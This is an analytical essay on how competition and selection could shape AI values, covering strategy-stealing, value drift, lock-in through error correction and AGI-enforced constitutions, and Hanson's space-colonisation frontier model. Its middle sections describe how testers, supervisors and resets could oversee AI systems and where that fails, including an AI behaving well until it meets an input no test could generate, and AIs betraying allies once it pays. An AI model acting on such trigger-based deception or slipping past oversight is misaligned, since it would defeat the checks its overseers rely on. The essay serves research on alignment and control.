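### Growing first and spending later

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed the assumption that agents with one set of values can copy any successful strategy used by agents with another. On this assumption, an AI that wants people to flourish and an AI that wants paperclips can both build factories, buy chips and defend themselves in the same way. They need to differ only at the end, when they decide how to use what they have acquired. The idea adapts the strategy-stealing argument from mathematics, which applies to certain two-player games,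 such as noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts. In these games the second player can't have a strategy that guarantees a win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

An example with two agents shows what this does to *s*. Both start with the same amount of capital, such as chips and power stations. Each generation, capital earns an income equal to itself, so an agent that reinvests everything doubles its capital. One agent, the giver, wants people to be well off and gives them 5% of its income each generation. The other, the hoarder, wants paperclips but makes none for now.

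The hoarder's capital grows by a factor of 2 each generation and the giver's by a factor of 1.95. The hoarder's advantage is therefore 2/1.95 − 1, or about 2.6%. If hoarders start with 1% of all capital, they will have half of it after about 180 generations. The advantage is smaller when capital earns less per generation, because 5% of a small income is a smaller fraction of the agent's total wealth:

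| Income per generation, as a share of capital | *s* if the giver spends 5% of income | *s* if the giver spends 0.5% | *s* if both defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.46% | 0.05% | 0 |
| 100% | 2.6% | 0.25% | 0 |
| 1,000% | 4.8% | 0.46% | 0 |

Suppose the giver realises it is falling behind and stops giving until the competition is over. Both agents then double every generation, so *s* is zero and each keeps the share it started with.

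Waiting also serves the giver's own goal. After 50 generations of doubling, a giver that gave away 5% of its income throughout has only 28% of the capital it would have had by waiting. Its gifts over that time total another 1.5% of that capital. So if later help counts as much as help now, a giver that waits can do more than three times as much good.

The calculation assumes that the waiting ends, which is the most doubtful part of the argument. If rivals can seize whatever an agent stops reinvesting, giving puts the agent at as much of a disadvantage in generation 500 as in generation 5. An agent that always copies the winning strategy would then never help anyone, and its good intentions would have no effect. Deferral protects values only if territory eventually becomes much easier to hold than to take, or if the competitors reach an agreement they can enforce.

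Deferral also requires patience. A reader replying to *Are selection forces selecting for or against altruism?* (Mati_Roy, 2020), an online discussion, quoted an older blog post by Christiano: "What natural selection selects for is patience." Christiano expected that, if selection is efficient, the most influential people in a thousand years will be those who care today about what happens then. This is a kind of selection on values, since how much an agent cares about the distant future is part of what it ultimately wants. But equally patient agents can have very different aims.

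Christiano was fairly optimistic about where this would lead. *Should we expect the future to be good* reconstructs his reasoning in three steps: people who care about the long term will have disproportionate influence, they share his values, and so the future will be good from his point of view. It challenges all three steps and concludes that we should be deeply uncertain. The second step looks especially weak for AI, because an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible by the end of time cares about the long term about as much as an agent can, but doesn't share Christiano's values.

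### Where copying the strategy fails

Locust values pose the most serious problem for the strategy-stealing assumption. An agent with these values cares only about expanding and consuming resources as fast as possible. Suppose it could reach the next galaxy 1% faster by burning most of the usable matter in the one it occupies. The paperclip maker needs that matter for paperclips and the giver needs it for people, so neither could match the locust's speed without burning what it was competing for.

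Bargaining with a locust doesn't help much either. When two agents with ordinary aims waste resources in a race, both would prefer to slow down and can gain from an enforceable agreement to do so. The same is true of most arms races. A locust has no such reason to agree, because it wants to burn resources and expand. The others would have to stop it by force or prevent anyone from creating it. It is unclear whether burning resources would make expansion much faster, or whether a locust that arrived second could dislodge the first settlers. Both questions depend on the physics of space travel and defence.

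Less exotic values could also put an agent at a disadvantage. An agent that refuses to deceive or to cause suffering can't copy a strategy that relies on either. An agent that protects human beings has to maintain breathable air and a food supply, and its enemies can threaten both. Some values may be easier to persuade people to adopt than others. Agents that stop to consider whether their aims are right may fall behind those that don't. And an AI that faithfully follows its owner's wishes may carry out the owner's mistakes, such as selling a crucial asset too early or entrusting a fortune to another AI that proves unaligned.

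Such a list proves less than it may seem to, because one can invent a rival with some advantage over almost any set of values. The rival affects the future only if somebody builds it, and then only as fast as its advantage allows. Keeping people alive might cost a rich AI civilisation very little. If it costs 0.5% of income while capital doubles each generation, rivals without this expense have an advantage *s* of 0.25% and need about 1,840 generations to go from 1% of capital to half. But a civilisation that refuses to use a weapon that would win a war outright might lose the whole contest in one generation.

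### The cost of trustworthy successors

If strategy stealing worked perfectly, values would stop affecting who gains power. Some writers call this value/competition decoupling. Agents could still compete, and could gain or lose power through skill and luck.

One objection is that agents differ in how much effort they need to put into making sure their future selves and successors still want what they want. An agent that cares about people gains nothing from a brilliant successor that doesn't, so it has to test each new design and may turn down a faster one that it doesn't understand. An agent that is happy for any descendant to be powerful can skip the tests and send copies far away without worrying whether they will remain loyal. Countries have gained lasting influence through colonies that later broke away, and a parent country that insisted on perfect loyalty might never have founded any.

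But an agent can also be too careless about preserving its values, because if its successors resemble it only slightly, their success does little to spread those values. Competition should therefore favour an intermediate degree of fidelity, which might be well short of perfect. Human history offers some support, since the most powerful societies today aren't the ones that try hardest to stamp out new ideas, but it is weak evidence about AI because people can't copy their minds exactly. Preserving its values puts an AI at a disadvantage mainly when it designs something better than itself, which is also when the self-designing programs in Harris's model can go wrong. If checking a new design takes half a percent of income, the table gives an *s* of 0.25% for a population that doubles each generation. If checking takes years while rivals expand, the disadvantage could be far greater.

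A related view is that selection will act mostly on values at first and on strategic competence later. An agent can spread because it wants things that happen to make it spread, or because it wants something else and plans well enough to spread anyway. Early AI systems may be short-sighted and inconsistent, much as people are, in which case those with more expansionist desires will grow faster. Once systems can plan over long periods, an agent that wants to give its resources away learns to grow first and give later, and the difference in growth mostly disappears.

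If this is right, the outcome depends on how many generations pass before good planners arrive. Suppose givers start with 99% of capital and hoarders have the 2.6% advantage until then. The givers would still have about 98.4% after 20 generations, but only about 39% after 200. Good planning would then preserve whatever mix was left, without restoring the earlier one.

Deferral also risks changing the values of the agent that practises it. A system that has pursued growth for a thousand generations might come to value growth for its own sake, or its designers might simplify it by removing a final goal that it never acts on. Neither change would slow the system down, so competition would not correct them. If simpler aims saved even a little effort, selection would favour them.

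### When cooperation pays

In the arguments discussed so far, expansionist agents gain from caring only about expansion. Millidge argues that competition can also favour kindness, friendship and a sense of justice, since it produced them in humans. A group whose members work together can defeat individuals who fight alone, but the group lasts only if it can deal with members who cheat. On this account, affection helps people cooperate, anger leads them to punish cheats, and moral rules pass on what earlier generations learned about living together.

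Millidge also doubts that fierce competition makes everything alike. Plankton compete intensely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single type has replaced the rest. One reason is frequency-dependent selection: when one type spreads, others gain from specialising against it, so its advantage shrinks. If the hoarders' advantage fell to zero once they owned 30% of all capital, their share would stop rising there.

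Cooperation depends on conditions that AI systems might not meet. The agents need roughly equal power, since an agent that could defeat all the others combined would not need allies. They also need to gain from trade, to communicate, and to meet often enough for reputations to matter. AI systems could have better memories than people and might be able to inspect one another's thoughts, which would make cheating harder. But Millidge notes that two AIs that each have a single goal, opposed to the other's, would have less to trade than two humans with many interests. Powerful AIs might also calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit them, instead of relying on rules such as "don't steal".

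Commenters on the talk pressed this last point. One distinguished caring about friendship for its own sake from behaving like a friend because it is useful. People drop a useful habit as soon as it stops working or they find a better one, and a strategic AI could drop its allies as easily. If so, competition would favour cooperation as a strategy without changing the underlying values. Another commenter could imagine machines building trust, coalitions and even something like affection among themselves, but saw no good reason to expect them to include humans.

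A coalition could still protect people if enough of its members already cared about them. Millidge therefore recommends aligning as many AIs as possible, so that they can band together against the few that somebody builds to make paperclips. In the example of the giver and the hoarder, the coalition could tax the hoarders instead of destroying them. Taking 2.5% of their capital each generation would reduce their growth factor from 2 to 1.95, the same as the givers'. But the coalition would have difficulty knowing whom to tax, because a hoarder behaves exactly like a giver that is waiting for a safer time to give.

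## How values, institutions and territory could be fixed

An AI that plans to grow first and give later must wait until giving is safe. Giving would become safe if selection stopped permanently. Selection stops if agents no longer differ, or if their differences no longer affect how fast they grow. Engineers and governments might stop it by locking in the goals of individual AI systems, the institutions that govern them, or the ownership of territory.

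### Storing a goal for a billion years

The simplest way to protect a file is to keep several copies and compare them regularly. Suppose an AI's goals take up 10 trillion bits, enough for a model with about 600 billion parameters of 16 bits each, and its owners keep 15 copies in different places. Once a year, a program compares the 15 copies of each bit and resets them all to the majority value. Between checks, each copy of a bit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of flipping, a far higher error rate than that of ordinary computer memory.

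The majority is wrong only if at least eight of the 15 versions flip in the same year. There are 6,435 ways to choose eight copies out of 15, and the chance that a particular eight all flip is (10<sup>−4</sup>)<sup>8</sup>, or 10<sup>−32</sup>. Each bit therefore has a yearly chance of error of about

6,435 × 10<sup>−32</sup> ≈ 6.4 × 10<sup>−29</sup>

Ten trillion bits kept for a billion years have 10<sup>22</sup> opportunities to go wrong, so the chance of even one error in all that time is about 6.4 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, less than one in a million. Fewer copies do much worse:

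| Copies | Expected number of errors in a billion years |
|---|---|
| 5 | 100 billion |
| 7 | 35 million |
| 9 | 12,600 |
| 11 | 5 |
| 13 | 0.002 |
| 15 | 0.0000006 |

Each additional pair of copies reduces the errors more than 2,600-fold. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that more efficient error-correcting codes give similar protection while making the file only a few times longer, and that similar methods keep errors out of long computations with modest overhead. A civilisation with rivals could spare the resources for this, especially since it would need such protection for only a few crucial files.

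The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but a meteorite can destroy every bit in a building, and a bug in the comparison program could corrupt all 15 versions at once. Storing the copies on different continents, and eventually on different planets, protects against the meteorite. The remaining dangers are a worldwide catastrophe and deliberate changes to the file. Somebody also has to replace worn-out hardware for the whole billion years, so the goals last only as long as a civilisation maintains them.

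Evolution depends on copying errors. DNA copies itself with about one error per 100 million bases in each generation. A human genome has roughly 3 billion bases, so each copy that a parent passes on contains about 30 new errors. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* describes a way to keep self-copying machines from evolving, which the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, recommends. Designers would encrypt the instructions for replication so that changing a single bit scrambles the entire decrypted text. A random change to an ordinary program alters one instruction and occasionally makes the program work better, but a machine with scrambled instructions can't build anything. Each new machine also receives a copy of the original encrypted file, so a mistake made in assembling one machine normally isn't passed on to the machines it builds.

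Yudkowsky describes an exception, which he compares to prions, the misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. If a missing atom in a robot arm causes it to build arms that lack the same atom, the fault spreads even though the instructions never change. Similarly, an AI system might pass on a habit through the notes or training data it leaves for its successors, while every system's original files stay intact.

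None of this stops selection on standing variation, because exact copying also preserves any hoarders that were there at the start.

### How learning can change a goal

Error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly. As Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge, it doesn't protect against changes that result from a program running exactly as it should. An AI that manages anything in the real world has to learn facts and adopt new ways of doing things. Its goals stay the same if they are stored in a separate file that learning never changes. Human values, however, seem to be spread over many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, all of which change with experience. If AI values are similar, learning could change them even if it happens without error.

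Goals also depend on the concepts people use to state them. Suppose engineers build an AI to protect people, and the world later contains uploads, partial copies of uploads and merged minds. The AI has to decide which of these are people, and its answer could change whom it protects even though nobody has altered the stored instruction.

Robin Hanson raised a related objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. MacAskill had argued that AIs could keep their values indefinitely because they don't have to die. Hanson answered that firms, clubs, cities and nations don't have to either, yet their values often change greatly. He added that software is immortal but consistently "rots". He also doubted that AI systems will keep their values in a separate module.

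The comparison with firms seems weak, because a firm has to replace its staff with people who want different things, whereas an AI institution could replace its staff with copies. Software is a better comparison. An old program's bits are usually intact, but it stops working because the systems it depends on have changed, so somebody has to modify it. An AI with perfectly stored goals might need frequent modification for the same reason, and each modification could change its goals.

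### Resetting, judges, votes and supervision

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose to deal with this by leaving most power with systems that have learned little since their last test. For example, an AI that drives lorries could be reset to a tested state every night, so its goals would have at most a day to drift.

This wouldn't work for an AI engineer that needs years to master a subject. It could instead work under supervisors, copies of itself that spend far less time on the subject and must approve each new design. They might be unable to judge whether a design is good, but they could block one that looked catastrophic. With good enough tools for reading an AI's internal computations, a supervisor could also detect a change in the engineer's goals without hearing the argument that caused it, so the supervisor couldn't be converted by it too.

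When it is unclear what the original goal implies in a new situation, the institution could start up fresh copies of the original AI and ask them to judge. Whoever briefed these copies could slant the briefing, so the institution would give many copies the facts and arguments in different orders, and let some comment on how to brief the others. If the verdict depended on the order, the copies themselves would recognise that something had gone wrong.

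Majority votes can correct drift that is effectively random. If each of 15 judges independently has a 1% chance of having drifted, the chance that at least eight have drifted is less than one in a trillion. But it is much safer to assume independence for memory errors caused by cosmic rays than for drift among copies of one mind. If the same bad argument persuades all 15 judges, they will agree on the wrong answer.

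Testing has a similar gap, because testers can't try inputs they are unable to produce. They can put an AI through thousands of simulated emergencies and, if they are as capable as it is, correct any detail that would reveal the simulation. But an AI might behave well until it sees the prime factors of a certain enormous number, which are easy to check but very hard to find. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest supervising an AI whenever it meets an input that nobody could have generated for a test.

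If all this failed, the institution could keep its systems away from troublesome arguments, or stop philosophical and even technological progress. This could preserve even an incoherent set of values. But a society that stopped developing technology while its neighbours continued would soon be unable to defend itself against them, so only an institution without serious rivals could take that step.

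Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the arguments about storing information, and about a dominant institution's ability to survive disasters and enemies, are solid. They are less certain about making AI systems that share the institution's goals and keep sharing them. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to avoid. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a stagnant society could achieve that. Leaving aliens aside, they also think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They think the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20% for this.

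All these methods preserve an AI's goals, so they help its makers only if the goals were right to begin with. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in requires only a relatively easy version of alignment, because the systems need no more than human-level ability and their values need only be close enough to the intended ones. The makers could also use very slow and expensive methods, because a dominant institution could ban any competitor that skipped them. Groups that are still competing can't impose such a ban, and every test they run slows their growth.

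If nobody solves the alignment problem in time, the three expect misaligned AI systems to rule the world. Those systems would presumably want successors that shared their goals, so they would have to solve it too. Until they did, their values could keep changing through drift and selection. A failure of alignment could therefore leave more time for selection to change AI values, as well as worse values to start from.

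### A constitution that enforces itself

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, turns these methods into a procedure for a hegemon: a country, company, alliance or world government that no rival can match militarily. The procedure relies on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any task at least as well as a person. A hegemon that wants to make some constitution permanent would proceed as follows:

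1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives this AGI the power to do so. The AGI might run the country itself. Or the hegemon might design all military and police AIs to obey the constitution, stop anybody from building ones that don't, and refer unclear cases to the AGI.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single attack can destroy them all.
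4. As the enforcers learn and change, it reloads the original AGI to check that they still have their original goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

Past rulers couldn't do this because they died and depended on soldiers and officials who could change sides. Automation would remove both problems. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also estimate what it would cost to watch the remaining population. In 2022, eight of Nvidia's A100 chips cost about $10 an hour to rent, and together they probably performed at least as many operations per second as a human brain. If software had used those operations as well as a brain does, a round-the-clock AI watcher would have cost about $88,000 per person per year. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, this would fall below $900.

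They doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary. The institution would mainly have to stop people from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power, or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. It would also have to keep its lead in AI or ban better systems, since a much more capable AI could do dangerous things that its watchers didn't understand. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a hack that would do limited damage in a divided world might spread everywhere in a centralised one.

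MacAskill thinks a dictator might not need surveillance, because most future beings will probably be AIs, and the designers of an AI can choose what it wants. A regime could therefore fill its territory with citizens who sincerely support it. The same technology could freeze moral opinion without a dictator if each generation designed the next to share its views. Digital people might even fix their own preferences, by adopting ones that include a wish to keep them.

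A constitution could allow voting and many different values, and still stop selection by taxing fast-growing systems until they grew no faster than the rest. The tax would work even if the authorities couldn't identify hoarders, as long as they could measure everyone's capital and apply the same limit to all.

Even without a global hegemon, a country could follow MacAskill's procedure to fix its own constitution within its borders, though this would affect the long-run future only if the country kept its share of world power. Two countries could also create an AGI to enforce a treaty between them, and both would gain if this prevented a war. Each would have to verify that all the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty, which would require a far better understanding of what goes on inside an AI than we have now.

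But a treaty that only prevented war would not limit peaceful growth. If two powers start out equal and one grows 1% more per generation, it will be twice as large as the other after 70 generations. To stop selection between them, the treaty would have to limit growth or settle in advance who gets which resources.

### Competition between societies

Holden Karnofsky considers lock-in one of the weakest points in his argument that this may be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), he lists the reasons past governments failed to make their arrangements permanent: leaders aged and died, new generations replaced old ones, nobody could monitor a whole society, and droughts or shortages disrupted plans. He thinks technology could remove all of these obstacles. He relies on the physicist Jess Riedel's informal *Value lock-in notes* (2021) for the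 claim that error correction could make a digital society extremely stable.

Karnofsky is much less sure that technology will end competition between societies. A government with complete control at home can still lose a war, and the threat of war affects every negotiation. If military competition continues among digital beings, he thinks the most ambitious, productive and aggressive of them might fill most of the galaxy. This is essentially the outcome the futility argument predicts, and it could happen even if every government involved had the technical means to fix its own values.

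Karnofsky gives three reasons why competition might end. The first developer of advanced AI could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead in technology, the major powers could agree to divide the galaxy, or space settlements could turn out to be easier to defend than to attack. Partial versions of these might together be enough to end it. If attacks were merely risky and expensive, for example, an agreement not to attack would be easier to keep.

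Hanson doubts the first of these. He argues that immortality doesn't lead to a takeover, since biologists until recently thought that individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete. He thinks the only scenario that comes close to giving one power permanent control is "foom", in which a single AI improves itself so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world, and he is sceptical of it. MacAskill's later essay avoids part of this objection, since treaties and easily defended territory don't require anyone to take over the world.

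MacAskill's book recommended institutions strong enough to restrain competition while humanity reflects on its values. Hanson guesses that such central powers would make values converge much faster than competition would. If he is right, institutions created out of fear of selection could themselves cause an early lock-in, perhaps of whatever opinions were popular when they took charge.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives almost the same list as Karnofsky: a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. Assadi finds it hard to see how a world with none of these could avoid an "evolutionary future", in which competition leads in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He thinks the spread of farming was such a change. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people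 from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over it.

Assadi's argument also gives a minimum probability for such a future. Suppose each of the three conditions has a 60% chance if the previous ones have failed. The chance that all three fail is then 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. These figures are only an illustration, since Assadi doesn't defend particular estimates. But for the result to fall below 1%, each chance would have to be about 78% or more, which is a lot of confidence to have in three separate political or technological developments.

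MacAskill and the Forethought paper both expect less upheaval once society has invented nearly everything it can, because no new technology can then undermine those in power. Assadi notes that rapid invention also protects against selection, because a practice that gives an advantage with today's technology may lose that advantage before it has spread far. Once technology stops changing, the same traits stay advantageous, and selection has time to spread them. The end of invention would therefore help a hegemon keep its values, but among uncontrolled competitors it would create the constant advantage assumed in the formula for takeover times.

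### Territory that is easier to hold than to take

Defence dominance, in which holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it, could end conquest without a world government or a treaty. The first owners of each star system could then keep it indefinitely. MacAskill points out that the method of allocation would matter enormously. "Finders keepers" would give nearly everything to whoever was most powerful when settlement began, while an auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Owners could still trade or give away star systems, but the final distribution would depend heavily on the initial one.

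Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, analyses a war between two technologically mature civilisations, one in the Milky Way and one in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. Each can use the energy of its entire galaxy. The attacker's fastest weapon is a set of lasers around many stars, all aimed at one spot a few hundred kilometres across, which together could deliver about 10<sup>35</sup> watts. Pulling the Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 10<sup>32</sup> joules, so the lasers could destroy it without warning in about a thousandth of a second.

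Hitting the target is harder, because the attacker sees where things were 2.5 million years ago and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars are still easy targets because they move predictably. But a habitat that changes its speed by one metre per second will be about 160 billion kilometres from its expected position after five million years, if nothing else disturbs its course. A defender could therefore survive by spreading its population over billions of habitats that keep changing course at random.

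Projectiles moving at close to the speed of light can find such habitats, because they carry sensors and can steer as they approach. But light from the launch arrives first, so a defender who sees it has more than 250,000 years of warning if the projectile travels at 90% of light speed, and about 25,000 years at 99%. The defender only needs to deflect the projectile. A sideways push of one metre per second, a century before impact, moves it about 3 million kilometres off course. It can steer back only while it has fuel and working sensors, and the defender's lasers can burn out the sensors. Millidge concludes that deflecting a projectile takes far less energy than launching it.

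Invasion fleets do worst because they have to brake. They must carry the braking fuel the whole way, and their exhaust would point at the defenders for thousands of years. An attacker would probably use more resources in the war than it could gain from the conquered galaxy. Wiblin, discussing Millidge's analysis for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, infers that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it.

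Millidge stresses that he isn't a physicist and could easily be wrong about details. He also makes exceptions for an attacker that hates the defender enough to attack even at a loss, and for a young or careless civilisation that keeps everything close to its stars. The second exception is a serious limitation, because his safe civilisation gives up a good deal of efficiency. It takes its stars apart for their hydrogen and lives in scattered habitats, instead of building huge energy collectors around the stars. Settlers who prepared for war might grow more slowly than neighbours who expected peace.

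MacAskill's argument is about single star systems, which distance protects less when the attacker is closer. Between stars four light years apart, the attacker's information is only eight years out of date when the beam arrives, and a change of one metre per second moves a habitat about 250,000 kilometres in that time. A narrow beam would still miss, but the area the attacker has to cover is about 400 billion times smaller than in the war with Andromeda. Wiblin emphasises that humanity now lives on one planet with a perfectly predictable orbit, which makes it as vulnerable as a civilisation can be. Distance does not protect AI systems from one another on Earth, so defence dominance in space would not protect them while they all still depended on the planet.

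Alien civilisations could also end a lock-in. Hanson argues that even a power that ruled Earth's civilisation for a very long time would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so nothing would last for ever. The Forethought paper describes aliens as the most likely outside threat, and cites models that put the first sighting billions of years away. Even a billion years would easily count as lock-in by the paper's definition. Territory already occupied might survive the encounter if defence is as easy as Millidge thinks. Otherwise, competition would resume between civilisations that had each kept their values fixed until then.

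What a territory's owners want can change even if their ownership is secure. Owners may change their minds or leave the territory to heirs with other aims. And if a territory contains a billion AI systems that copy themselves freely, the expansionist ones can displace the others without any change to its border.

### Variation, growth and dominant powers

These mechanisms therefore interfere with selection in different ways, and only some of them require one group to be in charge:

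| Mechanism | Stops new variation? | Stops differences in growth? | Needs a dominant power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correction and encryption | Yes, from copying errors | No | No |
| Resetting, judges, votes and supervision | Mostly, if alignment works | No, and the costs may slow growth | No, but rivals make the costs harder to bear |
| Designing successors | Yes, within each line of descent | No | No |
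| Constitution enforced by a hegemon's AGI | If the hegemon wants to | Yes, by taxing or suppressing fast growers | Yes |
| Treaty enforced by AGI | Only if the terms require it | Only if it limits growth or divides resources | No, but every major power must join |
| Defence dominance | No | Stops growth by conquest, but not growth within borders or into empty space | No |

No mechanism in the table stops selection among existing types unless it also restrains growth. A hegemon could do this alone. Without one, a combination might work. If every territory belonged to a group of AI systems with identical, accurately copied goals, and no group could take territory from another, selection could no longer change anything. But defence dominance protects only territory already claimed. While most of space is empty, it increases the reward for arriving first, which could favour the systems that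 give up everything else for speed.

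## A model of selection at the edge of space expansion

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) asks what kind of settler would end up leading a race for empty territory. Hanson was writing about the search for aliens. Some astronomers expected advanced civilisations to fill every available niche, while others expected peaceful societies that had given up growth, and both camps relied mostly on intuition. A comment by Carl Feynman suggested to Hanson that selection might eventually determine how settlers at the frontier behaved, whatever the first settlers wanted.

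### Seeds and oases

In the model, space is a desert with a few rich oases, such as stars. A settler arrives as a seed, a probe that can turn local material into a working economy. The colony grows, builds more seeds and launches them at oases farther out. One turn of this cycle is a replication generation, and it lasts

T = stay + stopping delay + distance / speed

The stay is the time a colony grows before it launches, and the stopping delay is the time a seed needs to slow down and settle in. The distance is the length of one hop between oases. Hanson also defines a growth factor per generation:

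G = resources / (cost per seed × mortality)

The resources are what a colony has left after building its launcher. Mortality is the number of seeds it has to launch for one, on average, to survive the trip. If a colony has enough left for 48 seeds and one in 16 survives, G = 3.

Colonists choose how long to stay, how far and how fast their seeds fly, and how much of their resources to put into "hardness", which is protection against hazards such as dust and cosmic rays. Every choice involves a tradeoff. For example, a longer stay produces more seeds but delays the next generation, and a longer hop covers more distance but loses more seeds on the way.

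### The fastest pace colonists can sustain

Far out in front, nearly every oasis is empty, so a seed that survives can always settle. Suppose the colonies there have G = 2, so that each generation has twice as many colonies as the last. Some of them could then launch a little sooner, with fewer seeds, and their line would still grow while pulling ahead of the others. Its descendants would become the new leading edge. The same thing can happen again for as long as G at the edge is above 1. But a line that hurries so much that its G falls below 1 dies out. The only stable leaders are therefore colonists whose strategy solves this problem:

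maximise distance / T, subject to G ≥ 1

Usually the limit binds and G is exactly 1, so on average only one of a colony's seeds founds a new colony, whether it launches ten or ten trillion. Similarly, a wild plant that scatters thousands of seeds leaves about one successor.

Suppose a colony needs 30 years to build its launcher and then produces eight seeds a decade. The seeds fly at half the speed of light, half of them fail every five light years, and stopping takes ten years. For each length of stay, this is the longest hop that still gets one seed through on average:

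| Stay (years) | Seeds launched | Longest hop (light years) | T (years) | Pace (fraction of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 | 15 | 80 | 0.188 |
| 50 | 16 | 20 | 100 | 0.200 |
| 60 | 24 | 22.9 | 116 | 0.198 |
| 90 | 48 | 27.9 | 156 | 0.179 |

Colonists who stay about 50 years will lead, even against a more prolific line that stays 90 years. Both lines hop 20 light years at a time, but the prolific line gets three seeds through each time instead of one, and its generations last 140 years. After 1,400 years, a single founder of the prolific line could have about 59,000 colonies in the tenth generation, while a founder of the 50-year line has on average one colony in its newest generation. The prolific line would win easily in a well-mixed population. But it has reached only 200 light years, a distance the 50-year line passed four centuries earlier, and the 50-year line is now at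 280.

So slower strategies disappear from the edge even if nobody who uses them dies, because their users fall behind. Biologists call this gathering of the fastest spreaders at an expansion front "spatial sorting" and have studied it in beetles and cane toads.

Hanson derives two further results for seeds that fail at a constant rate per light year. First, colonists at the edge never launch until their colony's growth has begun to slow, because until then waiting yields more than leaving. Second, they will spend heavily on hardness. Making a seed twice as hard raises its chance of survival to the square root of what it was, so in the example four hard seeds would replace 16 plain ones, and colonists would spend up to four times as many resources on each. If only one plain seed in a trillion survived, they would spend up to a million times as many. The paper's title refers to this kind of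 spending. Hanson compares the race to a wildfire that turns the easy kindling to ash and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched, though he doesn't estimate what fraction of all resources the race would consume.

### What "long enough" means

The result depends on four main assumptions:

- Colonists' values are diverse, or change enough to become diverse.
- Colonies have enough autonomy to act on their own values.
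- Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so the first to land keeps the oasis.
- The race has gone on long enough for selection to determine who is at the edge.

The assumption about property rights seems reasonable if no government was in place before the race began, since it is hard to see who could police seeds that travel at a substantial fraction of light speed. The lock-in methods already described could undermine the first two assumptions. The model also assumes that technology has stopped improving, that all oases are alike, and that travellers cross space in many short hops. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, points out that Hanson's colonists go through so many generations because they travel in short hops, and that direct flights to distant galaxies would involve far fewer.

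For the last assumption, the paper gives no number of generations or years, only phrases like "long enough", "eventually" and "far enough". The closest it comes to a measurement is a remark that a 1984 computer simulation by Bainbridge had shown selection effects over fairly small scales. The model therefore predicts an end state but not how quickly it would be reached.

Hanson acknowledged this kind of gap in *Re: predictions if wave passed here* (2000), a reply to critics on a mailing list who objected that life would surely fill the space behind the frontier. He agreed that all niches probably fill up eventually, and asked, "But when is eventually?" He added that he would need better estimates of the model's functions to say how much slower a second wave of settlers would be. Calculating how fast selection works at the edge would require the same estimates, along with some idea of how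 much colonists differ.

He returned to the model in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a 2008 book chapter about our descendants in a million years. He says the analysis needs "enough" stability of personalities across generations, "enough" generations and "enough" variation, but again gives no numbers. The chapter describes a frontier that has been expanding for hundreds of thousands of years. If generations last 100 years, there would be 3,000 of them in 300,000 years. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly a small difference in speed separates two lines.

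### How quickly a faster line gets ahead

Take the 50-year colonists and call them racers. Givers follow the same plan but spend a tenth of their output on the welfare of their inhabitants, so they need 55.6 years to prepare the same 16 seeds. Their generations last 105.6 years instead of 100. Sandberg gives a formula for such cases: over a distance L, a traveller with speed v₂ arrives before one with a lower speed v₁ by

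L × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂)

if both leave together. After 18 hops, or 360 light years, the racers' lead is 100 years. They arrive in year 1,800 and the givers in year 1,900, by which time the racers have reached the next oasis.

In general, if one line is faster by a fraction *e*, it completes 1/e + 1 hops in the time the other takes for 1/e. (Here *e* is 1/18, or 5.6%.) The faster line is then a full hop ahead and has first choice of the oases there. The size of the total population doesn't enter into this calculation, and neither does the faster type's share of it. In a well-mixed population, where everybody competes with everybody else, a rare type has to outgrow all its rivals, so the takeover times calculated earlier apply:

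| Advantage per generation | Hops until a one-hop lead at the edge | Well mixed, from 1% to half | Well mixed, from one in a million to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 4,600 | 13,800 |
| 1% | 100 | 460 | 1,390 |
| 10% | 10 | 48 | 145 |

The edge therefore speeds up selection about fivefold for a type that starts at 1%, and about fourteenfold for one that starts at one in a million. This is a much smaller effect than the image of a wildfire suggests. A tenfold error in estimating the advantage matters about as much as the difference between the two settings.

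The comparison also makes selection at the edge look stronger than it is. A one-hop lead gives the faster line an advantage only in the direction it is travelling, and it still has to spread sideways to take over the rest of the frontier. An advantage in growth also usually becomes a smaller advantage in speed. The givers give up 10% of their output but lose only about 5% of their speed, because flying and stopping take them as long as they take the racers. In the standard mathematical model of a spreading population, speed is proportional to the square root of the growth rate, so a type that grows 10% faster advances only 4.9% faster.

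### Luck at a thin edge

If each colony at the edge has on average one successor, many have none. In the example, each of a colony's 16 seeds has a 1 in 16 chance of surviving, so all of them fail 36% of the time. A line that always stayed at the edge would have only about a 10% chance of lasting the 18 hops that racers need to get a hop ahead. A single racer could therefore easily disappear before its speed put it ahead. With fifty independent lines of racers, the chance that all die out over that distance is only about 0.5%.

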